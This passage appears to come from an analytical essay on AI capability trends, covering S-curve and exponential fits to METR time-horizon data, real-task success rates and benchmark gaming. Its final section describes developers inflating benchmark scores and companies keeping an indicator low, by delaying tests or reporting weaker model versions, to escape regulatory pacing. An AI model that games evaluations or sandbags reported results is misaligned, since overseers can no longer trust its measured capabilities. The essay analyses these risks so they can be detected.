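Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data fit an S-curve, which eventually levels off, at least as well as an exponential curve. They fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models and found that growth had passed its fastest point on 6 June 2025. The S-curve's mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential.

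That comparison favours the S-curve for two reasons unrelated to future progress. First, the S-curve has three adjustable values, one more than the exponential. Second, Ge and colleagues measured errors in minutes, while METR fitted its line to logarithms. Predicting 150 minutes for a model whose horizon is 173 minutes adds 529 to the sum of squared errors. Predicting 20 seconds for a model whose horizon is two seconds adds only 0.09, although that prediction is wrong by a factor of ten. The S-curve could therefore achieve a low total error by fitting the latest models closely, even if it fitted the early ones poorly.

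An S-curve of this type levels off at twice its height at the turning point. Models released around June 2025 had horizons of about 100 minutes in the data Ge and colleagues used, which implies a ceiling of a little over three hours. Mythos Preview's interval starts at 8.5 hours, so that particular curve has failed.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a more careful model in which capability is the product of two S-curves, one for basic language models and one for reasoning. As growth from the first technology slows, the second takes over, and overall capability can look exponential for years. This model puts the turning point for reasoning in June 2026, though they say they did not aim for a rigorous forecast. They argue more broadly that a series can look exponential because breakthroughs keep arriving, and that its past slope doesn't guarantee another breakthrough. That argument holds even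 though the simpler curve failed.

*METR Time Horizons* (2026) reaches a related conclusion without an S-curve. It puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and forecasts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It expects this because developers cannot keep rapidly increasing the share of computing power they use for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). A company can raise that share from 3% to 30% only once, and after that the computing power it uses for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as its total computing power.

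### Real tasks inside AI companies

Naam objects that the chart measures the wrong tasks, whatever its shape. He estimates that AI reaches an 80% success rate on real work tasks about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. Estimates derived from the ECI and METR's data are 41 and 33 times as long.

Part of this gap arises because METR times skilled programmers who are new to the task, and someone who knows the field may be up to ten times as fast. If the full factor of ten applied, the remaining gaps would be about fourfold at Google and threefold at OpenAI. Those are still large, but errors in the human times or a different mix of tasks could explain much of them.

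Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon has risen much more slowly than forecasts implied. OpenAI's own figures are more mixed. Success rose from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. If we take 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths in these two ranges, we can solve METR's formula for each month.

| Success rate | Task length in March | Task length in October | Doubling time |
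|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | about 18 months |

The task length at 50% success grew almost as fast as METR's trend, but the length at 80% barely changed because success now falls off more gradually as tasks get longer. The calculation uses only two points per month, and the 80% row extrapolates to much shorter tasks than the data cover. Its result agrees with Naam's 16 minutes, though he first raised OpenAI's success rates to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks. Depending on the success rate they choose, someone could use the same company's data to argue that progress on real work is fast or slow.

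AI agents' success rate on real work can be misleading because researchers choose which tasks to give them. If researchers assign harder tasks as the agents improve, the success rate will understate the improvement. A fixed benchmark avoids this problem but eventually saturates.

### Gaming one indicator or many

A developer can tune a model to do well on a single well-known benchmark. If this raises the model's score by 20 points without making it more useful, anyone who relies on that benchmark sees the full 20-point gain, while an equally weighted average of 40 benchmarks that includes it rises by half a point.

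The average protects much less against broad training on test-like tasks. If such training raises 30 of the 40 scores by eight points each, with no benefit elsewhere, the average rises by six points. With 80 benchmarks, the average still rises by six points if three quarters of them respond in the same way. Dropping the suspect benchmarks can help, but it may also change the measured rate of progress, as it did in Zhu's price index.

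Developers don't need to intend this. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, which is why it has improved coding and mathematics so much. Most benchmarks also need answers that a computer can check. Training and testing therefore favour the same tasks, which Naam considers a selection bias in benchmarks generally. The poor results on METR's judgement tasks and Epoch AI's office work are what such a bias would produce, though these tests are small and depend on the scorers' opinions.

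A few indicators other than benchmarks can reveal score inflation that a large set of benchmarks would miss. If benchmark scores rise while independent judges see no improvement in finished work, there is reason to doubt the scores. Revenue is another check because it is harder to raise by training on test-like tasks, though it can lag behind real gains.

Companies can also game an indicator by keeping it low. They would have a reason to do this if governments slowed AI development whenever the indicator rose too fast, which OpenAI's proposal to pace development by pretraining perplexity might lead governments to do. Companies could delay a test or report results for a weaker version of a model. A second indicator from an independent source would make this harder to hide, but only if that source could publish without the company's permission.
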